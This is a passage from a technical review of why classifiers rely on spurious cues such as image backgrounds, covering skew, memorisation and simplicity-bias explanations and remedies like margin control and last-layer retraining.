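The symbols Ω and O mean that the lower and upper bounds hold up to constant factors. Both bounds are zero when p is 0.5 and increase with p. The 1/ln t rate matches the general result of Soudry and colleagues. Theorem 2 adds the numerators, which link the speed to the strength of the correlation.

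The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that both groups have the same core features, so the direction in which training pushes the cue weight depends only on p and the cue weight itself. Training pushes the weight up while w_sp B is below ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and down when it is above. If the cue weight starts at zero, w_sp B therefore never exceeds that value. The core features' contribution grows at least as fast as ½ ln(1 + t), and dividing the limit on w_sp B by this quantity gives the bound.

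After enough training, w_sp B is at least ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))], where c = 2(2M − 1)/B² and M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example. In the four-point case with p = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.23. The bound is quite loose there, since the actual cue weight rises to the upper limit of 1.10.

The same argument limits the loss ratio in all these tasks. If a majority example and a minority example have identical core features, their margins differ by 2w_sp B, so under the exponential loss the minority example's loss is at most p/(1 − p) times the majority example's. With the proportions of Waterbirds, the limit is 19.

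This limit depends on the groups' proportions, not their absolute sizes. It is 19 whether the minority group has 56 examples or 50,000, as long as the group makes up 5% of the data. The statistical skew remains in the larger dataset even if the geometric skew disappears.

### Copying the majority examples

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied examples, which makes a group larger without changing the max-margin classifier.

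For the digit task, they used each of 30,000 MNIST images twice, once with a cue that agreed with the label and once with one that disagreed. The cue was an extra image channel with its pixels either all off or all at the same brightness. This gave a balanced set of 60,000 examples. They then copied majority examples until the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one, for a total of 330,000 examples. Their appendix names the minority as the copied group in one sentence, but the construction it describes copies the majority.

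Nagarajan and colleagues combined each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with all ten patterns of coloured lines, giving 50,000 examples. Only one version in ten had the pattern for its class, so the patterns carried no information about the label. They then added 405,000 copies of the matching versions, raising the total to 455,000. They describe the result as a 10:1 ratio, though the counts give about 9:1 for matching to non-matching examples.

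They trained a fully connected network on the digits and a ResNet on the photographs. At test time, they changed the brightness of the cue and separately measured accuracy on examples where the cue disagreed with the label. In both tasks, the networks trained with the extra copies were less robust than those trained on the balanced data.

The two training sets in each comparison contain the same distinct images, so differences in variety can't explain the result. The set with copies is much larger, so the same number of passes takes more steps. According to the theory, more steps should reduce reliance on the cue, so this difference probably makes the experiment more conservative. The comparison shows that the number of examples matters on its own, but not that the networks would have relied less on the cue if training had continued.

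An experiment on the obesity data comes closer to testing the effect of time. Nagarajan and colleagues built two training sets of 500 examples each, with the same number of distinct people in the majority and minority groups. They copied majority examples until the majority made up 75% of one set and 85% of the other. They trained linear classifiers for up to 10,000 passes, far longer than it took to label every training example correctly. Public transport's share of the weight vector fell slowly towards its final value near zero, and more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

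This agrees with Theorem 2, but the data don't quite meet its conditions. The digit experiment uses the same images in both groups, whereas here the groups contain different people, so their core features can't have exactly the same distribution. Having equal numbers of people in each group makes a large geometric skew less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### From linear classifiers to networks

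A linear classifier can use the core feature from its first training step, but a neural network may first have to construct that feature from its inputs, and learning the cue can interfere with this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a two-layer network. The label in the paper's task depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label for every majority example.

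The network learns the cue first, and its weight on the cue grows exponentially. The majority examples soon have large margins, so their gradients shrink. Because these examples supply most of the training signal, little is left to drive learning of the core feature. When the minority share is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, even after as much training as the network would need to learn the rule if there were no cue.

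The failure depends on how common each group is and how difficult the two features are to learn. Because these networks see new examples at every step, it doesn't require memorising a fixed training set or depend on which of that set's examples lie nearest the boundary.

In simulations with larger minority shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network eventually learns the core feature too. Some neurons specialise in it while others keep responding to the cue, so the network doesn't forget the cue in this case either. In simplified equations for a single neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is about 0.40 for a share of 10% and 0.09 for a share of 1%, so the network learns the core feature considerably later when the minority is rarer. The proof covers only very small minority shares, and the results for larger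 shares rest on the simulations and the simplified equations.

However, imbalance doesn't always lead to failure. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum of the numbers was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. The cue gave the wrong answer on all 2,048 test lists, and they counted a run as successful if the network labelled every test list correctly in at least one check. Each setting had 30 runs.

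| Majority share p | p/(1 − p) | Successful runs, one layer | Minority gradient divided by majority gradient, one layer | Successful runs, two layers | Minority gradient divided by majority gradient, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 7% | 2.4 | 43% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 0% | 8.8 | 77% | 16.8 |

The one-layer results match the statistical explanation. Success becomes rarer as the majority grows, and the gradient ratio stays close to p/(1 − p), the value at which the two groups' contributions to the update cancel out. At a majority share of 90%, the two gradients also point in almost exactly opposite directions at the end of training, so the network keeps relying on the cue.

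In the two-layer networks, imbalance had the opposite effect. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the network has learned the cue, the majority examples contribute very little to the gradient, and the large gradients from minority examples can then reorganise the network around the true rule. They call their evidence for this mechanism correlational. The gradient ratio of 16.8 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.7.

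With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs at a 90% share reached perfect accuracy, but 15 of those later went back to relying mostly on the cue.

These results don't contradict Theorem 2, because no linear boundary separates odd sums from even ones, so the task is not easy to learn. But they show that balancing the groups isn't enough to make a network learn the core feature. At a 50% share the cue carries no information about the label, so the failure of all 30 two-layer runs there must have another cause. The strict definition of success may be part of the explanation, since a network that got 2,047 of the 2,048 lists right would count as a failure.

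### Failures that remain in balanced data

Nagarajan and colleagues think the two skews probably account for every failure of linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks, because their upper bounds on the cue's influence fall to zero when the skews disappear. They don't extend this claim to neural networks, and one of their experiments is evidence against extending it. The ResNet trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 set, with neither skew, was still not completely robust to changes in the coloured lines.

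Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a cause specific to how networks learn representations. Another possibility is that changing the brightness of the lines at test time made some images unlike any in the training set, which could lower accuracy even if the network had never associated the lines with particular classes.

Lynch and colleagues still found a gap after removing every spurious correlation they could think of. This counts against the broader claim that the two skews fully explain the drop in accuracy under distribution shift and that careful data augmentation and class balancing can remove it. It is weaker evidence against the statistical explanation itself, because one can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the classifier relied on a cue.

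It is also difficult to verify that every correlation has been removed. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a 2021 follow-up by Nguyen, Nagarajan, Sedghi and Neyshabur, found that the group labels in standard image benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in the data. For example, a dataset could balance its labelled groups by having equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background, but still have most of the waterbirds in brighter pictures. Early training would then still push the classifier towards using brightness.

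## The memorisation view: minority examples are fitted by their noise

On the memorisation view, a network classifies majority examples by their background and learns each exception from an incidental detail, such as a particular branch or patch of light. New pictures of waterbirds on land don't contain those details, so the network relies on the background and labels them as landbirds.

### Larger models and a noisy core feature

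Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues came to this explanation by studying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They trained increasingly wide versions of a small ResNet on CelebA. For Waterbirds, they gave a linear classifier a growing number of random combinations of a pretrained network's outputs. In both cases, they weighted the training losses so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. Once the models were large enough to fit every training example, making them even larger reduced the average test error but increased the error on the worst group.

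To explain this, they analysed a linear classifier with a noisy core feature, a less noisy cue and many inputs of pure noise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority, and the noise in the core feature is as large as its signal. The core feature points to the wrong class for about 159 examples, while the cue does so for only 100. A classifier that relies on the cue therefore has fewer examples to memorise. Memorising takes extra weight, so the max-margin classifier tends to rely on the cue.

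The theorem applies when the minority group makes up at most one in 2,001 examples. With enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable case with no noise inputs, where memorisation is impossible, weighted training brings the worst-group error below a quarter.

But the effect of model size depends on the weighting. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. In *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues used ordinary training on two families of image networks and the language model BERT, and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Extra capacity seems to cancel the benefit of weighting rather than create the reliance on the cue.

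When the core feature is noisy, the cue is also useful for prediction, with or without memorisation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss, so using the cue can improve predictions on data like the training set. To isolate memorisation, we need a task with a perfect core feature.

### Memorisation with a perfect core feature

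Puli, Zhang and colleagues construct such a task in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The label is +1 or −1, and one input, the core feature, always equals it. A second input, the cue, is B times the label for 90% of training examples and −B times the label for the rest. The other inputs are noise, drawn independently from a bell curve. A linear model with weight 1 on the core feature and 0 on every other input gives every example a margin of exactly 1.

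A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs and B = 10 reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with a loss of about one billionth. On test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, but only about 30% of new minority examples.

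On this view, a classifier can use smaller weights by relying on the cue and memorising the exceptions than by relying on the core feature. Suppose that one of the 1,000 training examples is an exception. A cue weight of 0.15 contributes 1.5 to the margin of every other example and −1.5 to that of the exception. To correct the exception, the classifier can set its noise weights to 0.0084 times the exception's own noise values. The squares of these 298 values add up to about 298, so the correction adds about 2.5 and brings the exception's margin to 1. The same weights change the other margins by only about 0.14 on average, because those examples have unrelated noise.

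This classifier's weight vector has a length of about 0.21, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the core feature. But a new exception has different noise, so it gets a margin of about −1.5.

Puli and colleagues' theorem extends this argument to k exceptions among n examples. The noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The correction to each exception grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with √d. With enough inputs, the classifier can fit the exceptions with little effect on the others.

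The theorem requires fewer than n/10 exceptions, at least C₁k log(3n) inputs and a cue larger than C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Under these conditions, the cue contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). For a new minority example, the two contributions then have a negative sum, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so accuracy on the minority is at most 50%.

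Puli and colleagues conclude that this failure doesn't require more weights than examples. Their proof supports this only in extreme cases, because its value for C₁ is between five and six million. For a single exception among 1,000 examples, the proof requires about 45 million inputs and a cue more than 4,000 times as large as the core feature. When there are fewer inputs than examples, it applies only to training sets of more than 100 million examples. These constants come from loose inequalities, and the example with one exception shows that the cue can outweigh the core feature in much smaller problems, though the theorem does not cover the simulation.

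The simulation may not have reached the max-margin classifier. It has about 100 exceptions, and noise weights that fit all of them considerably disturb the other 900 examples. An approximate formula for Gaussian data, of the kind Montanari and colleagues derived, suggests that fitting the data without the core feature would require a noise weight vector of length almost 10, compared with a core weight of 1. The max-margin classifier should therefore rely almost entirely on the core feature and classify nearly every new exception correctly. If so, the 30% accuracy is a result of how the classifier was trained, perhaps because training stopped too early or used an adaptive optimiser.

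A variant with 800 inputs fits the theory better. Puli and colleagues added a very small penalty on large weights, which pushes training towards the max-margin direction. Test accuracy was about 50%, and the same formula predicts 51%. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, probably because they favour the cue, which needs only a small weight.

A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each still had a test accuracy below 40% after 40,000 passes. But with 200 hidden units, it had about 20,000 weights, so this result leaves open whether excess parameters are necessary.

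### The objection to the geometric explanation

Puli and colleagues object that Nagarajan and colleagues show only that the max-margin classifier gives the cue a positive weight, and that a positive weight need not cause errors. They trained a linear classifier that gave the cue a positive weight and still labelled every new minority example correctly. They also say that Nagarajan and colleagues' linear models have more weights than training examples.

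The point about errors is right, since Theorem 1 of the geometric explanation limits only the cue's weight.

The point about excess weights applies to the digit experiment, but Theorem 1 doesn't require them. The obesity experiment had far fewer features than training examples, and its classifier still mislabelled many test examples where the cue disagreed with the label. A cue can therefore cause errors even in a max-margin classifier with no excess weights, and the obesity data show this more directly than the simulation does.

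The two explanations also differ less than the objection implies. The noise inputs in Puli and colleagues' task have the same distribution in every setting and are independent of the cue, so they can count as part of the core features in Theorem 1. In the example with one exception, fitting that exception without the cue takes weights of length about 0.06, while fitting all 1,000 examples without it takes a length of 1, because no single set of noise weights makes them all easier to fit. This large geometric skew exists because noise makes a small group easy to fit.

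Something similar may happen in the digit experiment. Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that larger samples need larger weights because they contain more unusual shapes. Another possibility is that the 50,000 random features contain enough incidental detail to separate a small sample with small weights.

If the minority is easy to fit because its birds have clear shapes, the classifier should still recognise most new birds on the unusual background, but if it is easy to fit because of noise, the classifier may get nearly all of them wrong. Theorem 1 alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

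### Equal margins as a remedy

In this task, a classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. The max-margin classifier only needs each margin to be at least 1, so it can give majority examples much larger margins than minority examples. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins.

They prove that with fewer input dimensions than examples, the only linear classifier with equal margins in their task uses the core feature alone. Any weight on the cue would make the two groups' margins differ by a fixed amount, and random noise can't cancel that difference on every example. With more input dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, including some that rely on noise. The proof therefore doesn't cover the large networks in their image experiments.

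They use four loss functions, which they call margin control:

- σ-damp multiplies the margin m by 1 − σ(m/T) before computing the logistic loss, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and T sets the scale. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. The paper gives 0.278T, which is the damped score at that point.
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u and then rises again as its mirror image.
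- marg-log adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Spectral decoupling, which other researchers had proposed for different reasons, adds λf².

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. In the columns marked "with labels", the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point. In the other columns, they used the average accuracy across classes. Just Train Twice, an older method, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

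| Method | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| marg-log | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 |

All four losses beat ordinary training in every column, and also on a data set of online comments, where ordinary training reached about 60% and the new losses 66% to 70%. Their advantage on CelebA is larger without group labels. With labels it is less certain, because the standard deviation for ordinary training was 9.4 points. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from well-tuned ordinary training, which is higher than any result from the new losses here.

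Puli and colleagues think good training settings work partly because they control margins. On CelebA, adjusting the learning rate and the penalty on large weights changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority.

The success of these losses doesn't show that memorisation caused the failure. In the four-point cow-and-camel data, where there is no noise to memorise, equal margins also require a cue weight of zero. Equal margins can even leave weight on the cue if the core feature varies in strength. In the earlier example, where the nearest majority and minority birds have core values of 0.2 and 1, equal margins require a cue weight 0.4 times the core weight, the same ratio as in the max-margin classifier.

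### Evidence from memorisation scores

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without noise inputs in a similar linear task. The cue agreed with the label for 90% of training examples and was five times as strong as the core feature. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the cue first but then shifted to the core feature and labelled new minority examples correctly. With noise inputs, it used the noise to memorise the minority training examples and failed on new ones. Once memorisation had brought the training loss close to zero, little training signal remained for learning the core feature.

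Under their theorem, the classifier's prediction follows the cue on new examples if there is noise, the cue is strong enough, and the number of noise inputs is much larger than log n. The last condition looks too weak, because a few noise inputs can't fit many exceptions. Puli and colleagues' requirement that the number of noise inputs grow with the number of exceptions is more plausible.

Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation on Waterbirds. They estimated each training picture's self-influence, which is how much the model's probability for the correct label would fall if that picture were left out of training. Under ordinary training, minority pictures had higher self-influence than majority pictures.

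We would expect this from memorisation, but rarity alone could also produce it. Even in the four-point data, minority examples keep a higher loss and so affect the weights more. Leaving out one of 56 pictures may also remove useful information about the birds' shapes.

The proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, first trains two networks on separate halves of the data, so that each picture gets a prediction from the network that wasn't trained on it. A final network then trains with a larger loss on the pictures where that prediction was wrong. Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. Self-influence scores also became lower and more even across groups.

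However, an earlier method reached 88.1% and 89.1% by inferring the groups from mistakes on unseen images, then training to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. Most of the gain may therefore come from identifying the minority rather than from anything specific to memorisation.

### Evidence from individual neurons

If networks memorise minority pictures, a few neurons might store the details. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by setting to zero the one to three channels with the largest weights or the largest gradients. A channel is a group of weights that produces one internal map of the image.

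On Waterbirds, training accuracy changed by up to 12 points for the minority and at most 2.2 points for the majority. A 12-point change is about 22 of the 184 training pictures of landbirds on water. On CelebA, zeroing a single channel changed accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and at most 4.9 points for any other group.

A group that the network barely fits could be sensitive to any damage to the network, because many of the group's pictures lie close to the boundary, so it is useful to compare the effects on training and test accuracy. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, but test accuracy by only 0.3. This supports memorisation, although a small net change can hide errors and corrections that cancel out.

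But this network hadn't memorised most of its exceptions. It correctly classified only 47.8% of landbirds on water in the training set and 35.7% in the test set. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 69.6% and 57.0%. Memorisation could explain the roughly 12-point gap between training and test accuracy in each group, but not the errors on the training pictures.

You et al. then trained the network further so that its internal representation of a picture would match that of a copy without the critical channels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. The new training also replaced the usual classification loss with squared error. With the usual loss, accuracy reached only 71.3%. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their target, so part of the improvement may come from margin control.

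In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) removed channels one at a time from a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA until its prediction for a chosen picture flipped, while trying to preserve its other predictions. Pictures of blond men needed considerably fewer removals than other pictures. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels associated with one of these pictures improved test accuracy on the worst group. This result ties the channels to the failure more directly than You and colleagues' experiment, in which test accuracy hardly changed.

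The FairDropout training method shares some neurons across all examples and assigns each example a few of the others. This is meant to confine memorisation to the assigned neurons, which are switched off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with those neurons on and about 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in training can't explain the gap. But switching the neurons off may also make the network more likely to predict "blond", which would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network had memorised nothing.

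The gain was smaller in a benchmark where the researchers had no group labels and tuned every method on its worst class. FairDropout reached 75.6% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. The figures for Waterbirds were 77.8% and 57.6%.

### How to tell memorisation from the skews

High training accuracy and low test accuracy on the minority don't establish that the classifier fitted those examples by their noise, because geometric skew can produce the same gap. The earlier example with birds of varying shape had such a gap with no noise inputs. We also need to know what the classifier relies on to label the training pictures correctly.

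A researcher could test for memorisation by taking a training picture of a waterbird on land and pasting the bird onto a different land scene. If the network had memorised details of the original scene, it should now often classify the bird as a landbird, whereas its prediction should stay the same if it had recognised the bird's shape. A new photograph of the same bird would also be useful, because the network may have memorised a detail of the bird itself.

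Researchers could also vary the number of noise inputs while keeping the core feature and the size of each group fixed. The effect of skews that come from the shapes or the group sizes should stay about the same, whereas memorisation should become easier as noise inputs are added. Bayat and colleagues' comparison is a simple version of this test, and its result supports the memorisation explanation in their linear task.

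Other results show that networks can fail on minority examples without memorising them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks failed on a very rare minority even though they had no fixed training set to memorise. Nagarajan and colleagues' copying experiment also suggests that group size has a separate effect. Each digit appeared with both values of the cue, so any detail that identified a minority example also appeared in a majority example with the same label. Copying the majority examples still made the network less robust.

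Longer training could help distinguish memorisation from the statistical skew. If the statistical explanation is right, a linear classifier's reliance on the cue should slowly fade relative to its use of the core feature. If the max-margin classifier itself relies on memorised noise, further training should increase the margins of the training exceptions without making new exceptions easier to classify.

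## The easy-feature view: networks prefer cues that are simpler to learn

Shape and background are rarely equally easy to extract from a picture, although the explanations based on skews and memorisation would apply even if they were. A network can detect water from colour and texture across most of the image, but to recognise a duck it has to combine edges into an outline that changes with the bird's pose. On the easy-feature view, networks rely on the background because it is easier to learn. Minority examples look hard because labelling them requires a feature that the network learns late, poorly or not at all.

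### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. If all positive values belong to one class and all negative values to the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate across five bands, the boundary needs four.

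In their best-known experiment, they joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so each half of the image indicated the label. One network, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone. They trained GoogLeNet and three other standard networks on 50,000 joined images, then randomly shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the vehicles left the networks' outputs almost unchanged, while shuffling the digits made their predictions no better than chance.

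This training set contains no minority examples, a gap that Nagarajan and colleagues saw in theories of this kind. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues partly fills that gap. One input was a linear feature that could predict only 95% of the labels, and each of the other inputs was a seven-band feature that could predict all of them. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. Without the linear feature, networks learned the other features and reached 100%.

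A network can therefore rely on a simple cue even when a perfect core feature is present and learnable. But the exceptions here are milder than those in Waterbirds, because their linear feature was close to zero, whereas a waterbird on land has a full land background that points to the wrong class. Training accuracy was also between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so the networks probably memorised many of the exceptions.

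Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent leads a network with one hidden layer to rely almost entirely on a linear feature when a three-band feature is equally predictive, even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance. This differs from the geometric explanation, in which a classifier uses the cue because it widens the margin. Here, the network relies on the simple feature even though using both features would give a wider margin between the inputs.

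The easy-feature explanation would be circular if "simple" just meant "whatever networks learn first". In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial images because they had no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) uses small networks to test which features are simpler in more realistic images. A shallow network classified land and water scenes with 78.4% accuracy but reached only 60.4% on birds cut out of their backgrounds, while a ResNet-50 reached 96.2% on the same kind of cut-outs. By this measure, the background is simpler than the bird, regardless of which one a large network uses. In CelebA,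 however, Vasudeva et al. found no significant difference in complexity between hair colour and gender, so simplicity bias doesn't obviously explain the errors on blond men.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. It stalled LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, where the cue gave most examples large margins and left little gradient for learning the core feature. The logistic loss scales the gradient from an example with margin m by 1/(1 + e^m), so the factor for a picture with a margin of 5 is about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start, when the margin was about 0.

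The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

They illustrated it with two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now reached almost zero loss using the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

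Their theorem covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights. When two features occur in the same examples and one is stronger, strengthening it further reduces the network's response to the other at the end of training. The remedy they derive from this, a penalty on large scores, is one of the margin-control losses described earlier.

### Predictive features and available features

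A feature's strength in this theorem depends on both how well it predicts the label and how large it is in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, defining a feature's *predictivity* as how reliably it indicates the training labels and its *availability* as how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Researchers generated each training example from two numbers, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a cue that matched it no more often. They spread both numbers over 100 inputs and made the cue up to 64 times as large as the core feature. Because the core feature was imperfect, even the best classifier might use the cue somewhat, so they measured how much more each model relied on the cue than that classifier did. Networks relied too heavily on a large cue when the two features were equally predictive.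 If the cue was large enough, networks could rely on it more than on the core feature even when it was less predictive. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers.

Linear models had almost no such bias. The max-margin classifier in the earlier example made fewer errors when the background was fainter, but that result depends on separable data. The classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and a linear model can make up for a small input with a large weight without increasing the loss.

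Hermann and colleagues also varied availability in Waterbirds, using a ResNet-18. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds. This is good evidence that the background's prominence affects accuracy, separately from how often the background matches the bird. But the geometric explanation also predicts that a fainter cue reduces accuracy less, so these results don't rule it out.

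### How ease of learning and skews combine

A classifier can fail even when the cue and the core feature are equally complex. In the linear tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, a linear classifier can use both features directly, and the cue is less predictive. Later work is sometimes unclear about this. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, describes "easy-to-learn" tasks as ones where the core feature is harder to learn, but none of Nagarajan and colleagues' five original constraints requires this.

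When the cue is also easier to learn, the two causes reinforce each other. In the model of early training in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the network learns the cue faster than the core feature if

β_cue (2p − 1) > β_core,

where p is the majority share and each β is the strength of a feature. With the proportions of Waterbirds, p is 0.95 and the cue needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If p were 0.6, it would need to be five times as strong.

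In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the cue's complexity and its agreement with the label independently. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one set of tasks, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers and the cue was the product of a smaller set, such as four others. Products of more numbers are harder for a network to learn, so changing how many numbers the cue included changed its complexity. They say their data generally meet Nagarajan and colleagues' five constraints, although the theorems about linear classifiers don't apply to products. The networks saw new examples throughout training, so they couldn't memorise a fixed training set.

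Simpler cues and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature. Even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, above which training time rose sharply. But the networks eventually learned the core feature, even when the majority group made up 99% of the examples.

Their analysis shows why the delay depends on the majority share. Suppose the network has learned the cue as well as it can and hasn't started on the core feature. Majority examples then have a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)) and minority examples have the negative of that. Each majority example pushes on the weights with strength 1 − p, and each minority example with strength p. The average push is 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 if there were no cue, so the signal for learning the core feature shrinks by a factor of

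4p(1 − p).

This factor is 0.19 for the proportions in Waterbirds and 0.04 when the majority share is 99%. Half of the remaining signal comes from the minority, however small that group is. The factor is zero when there are no minority examples, as in the images that joined digits to vehicles. Gradient starvation is therefore most severe when the statistical skew is greatest, and it begins earlier when the cue is simpler.

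As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some neurons kept responding to the cue after the network had learned the core feature, at least when the correlation was strong. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula for the loss, the best contribution from the cue falls from ln(p/(1 − p)) to half that value as the core feature's contribution grows. For p = 0.9, it falls from 2.20 to 1.10, which is where the cue weight settled in the four-point data.

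*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) compares three kinds of task using small networks. When both features were linear and the classes were well separated, ordinary training was robust until about 99% of the data came from the setting where the cue was linked to the label. The paper contrasts this with the failure of max-margin classifiers. However, its data were compact clusters in two dimensions, which probably have little geometric skew.

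When the core feature was complex, networks relied more on the cue as that complexity increased, and larger networks were more robust. When the classes overlapped on the core feature, larger networks were less robust, especially if few examples broke the link between cue and label. This could help explain why studies disagree about how model size affects robustness. Extra capacity can help a network learn a complex core feature, but it can also help the network memorise examples whose core feature is misleading.

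### Has the network learned the core feature?

A network that relies on the background may have no usable representation of the bird, or it may represent the bird but give that information too little weight. Accuracy on minority pictures can't show which is true.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish them by dividing the network in two. All layers except the last convert a picture into a list of numbers, its *representation*. The last layer is a linear classifier that takes those numbers as input. Last-layer retraining has four steps:

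1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Compute representations for a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to them, with a penalty that favours using few of the numbers.

The final classifier weights are the average of ten fits, each on a different balanced subset. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups.

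| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fall because they are weighted by the training proportions, under which the cue helps. The gains on the worst group come entirely from reweighting features the network had already computed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is the last layer's weights, not the features.

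In another of their tests, which needed no retraining, a network trained on standard Waterbirds proportions had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when the same kinds of birds appeared on plain grey. For a network trained without minority pictures, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Most waterbirds on land are therefore easy to classify from the shape information that these networks already extract, and they look hard because the background outweighs it.

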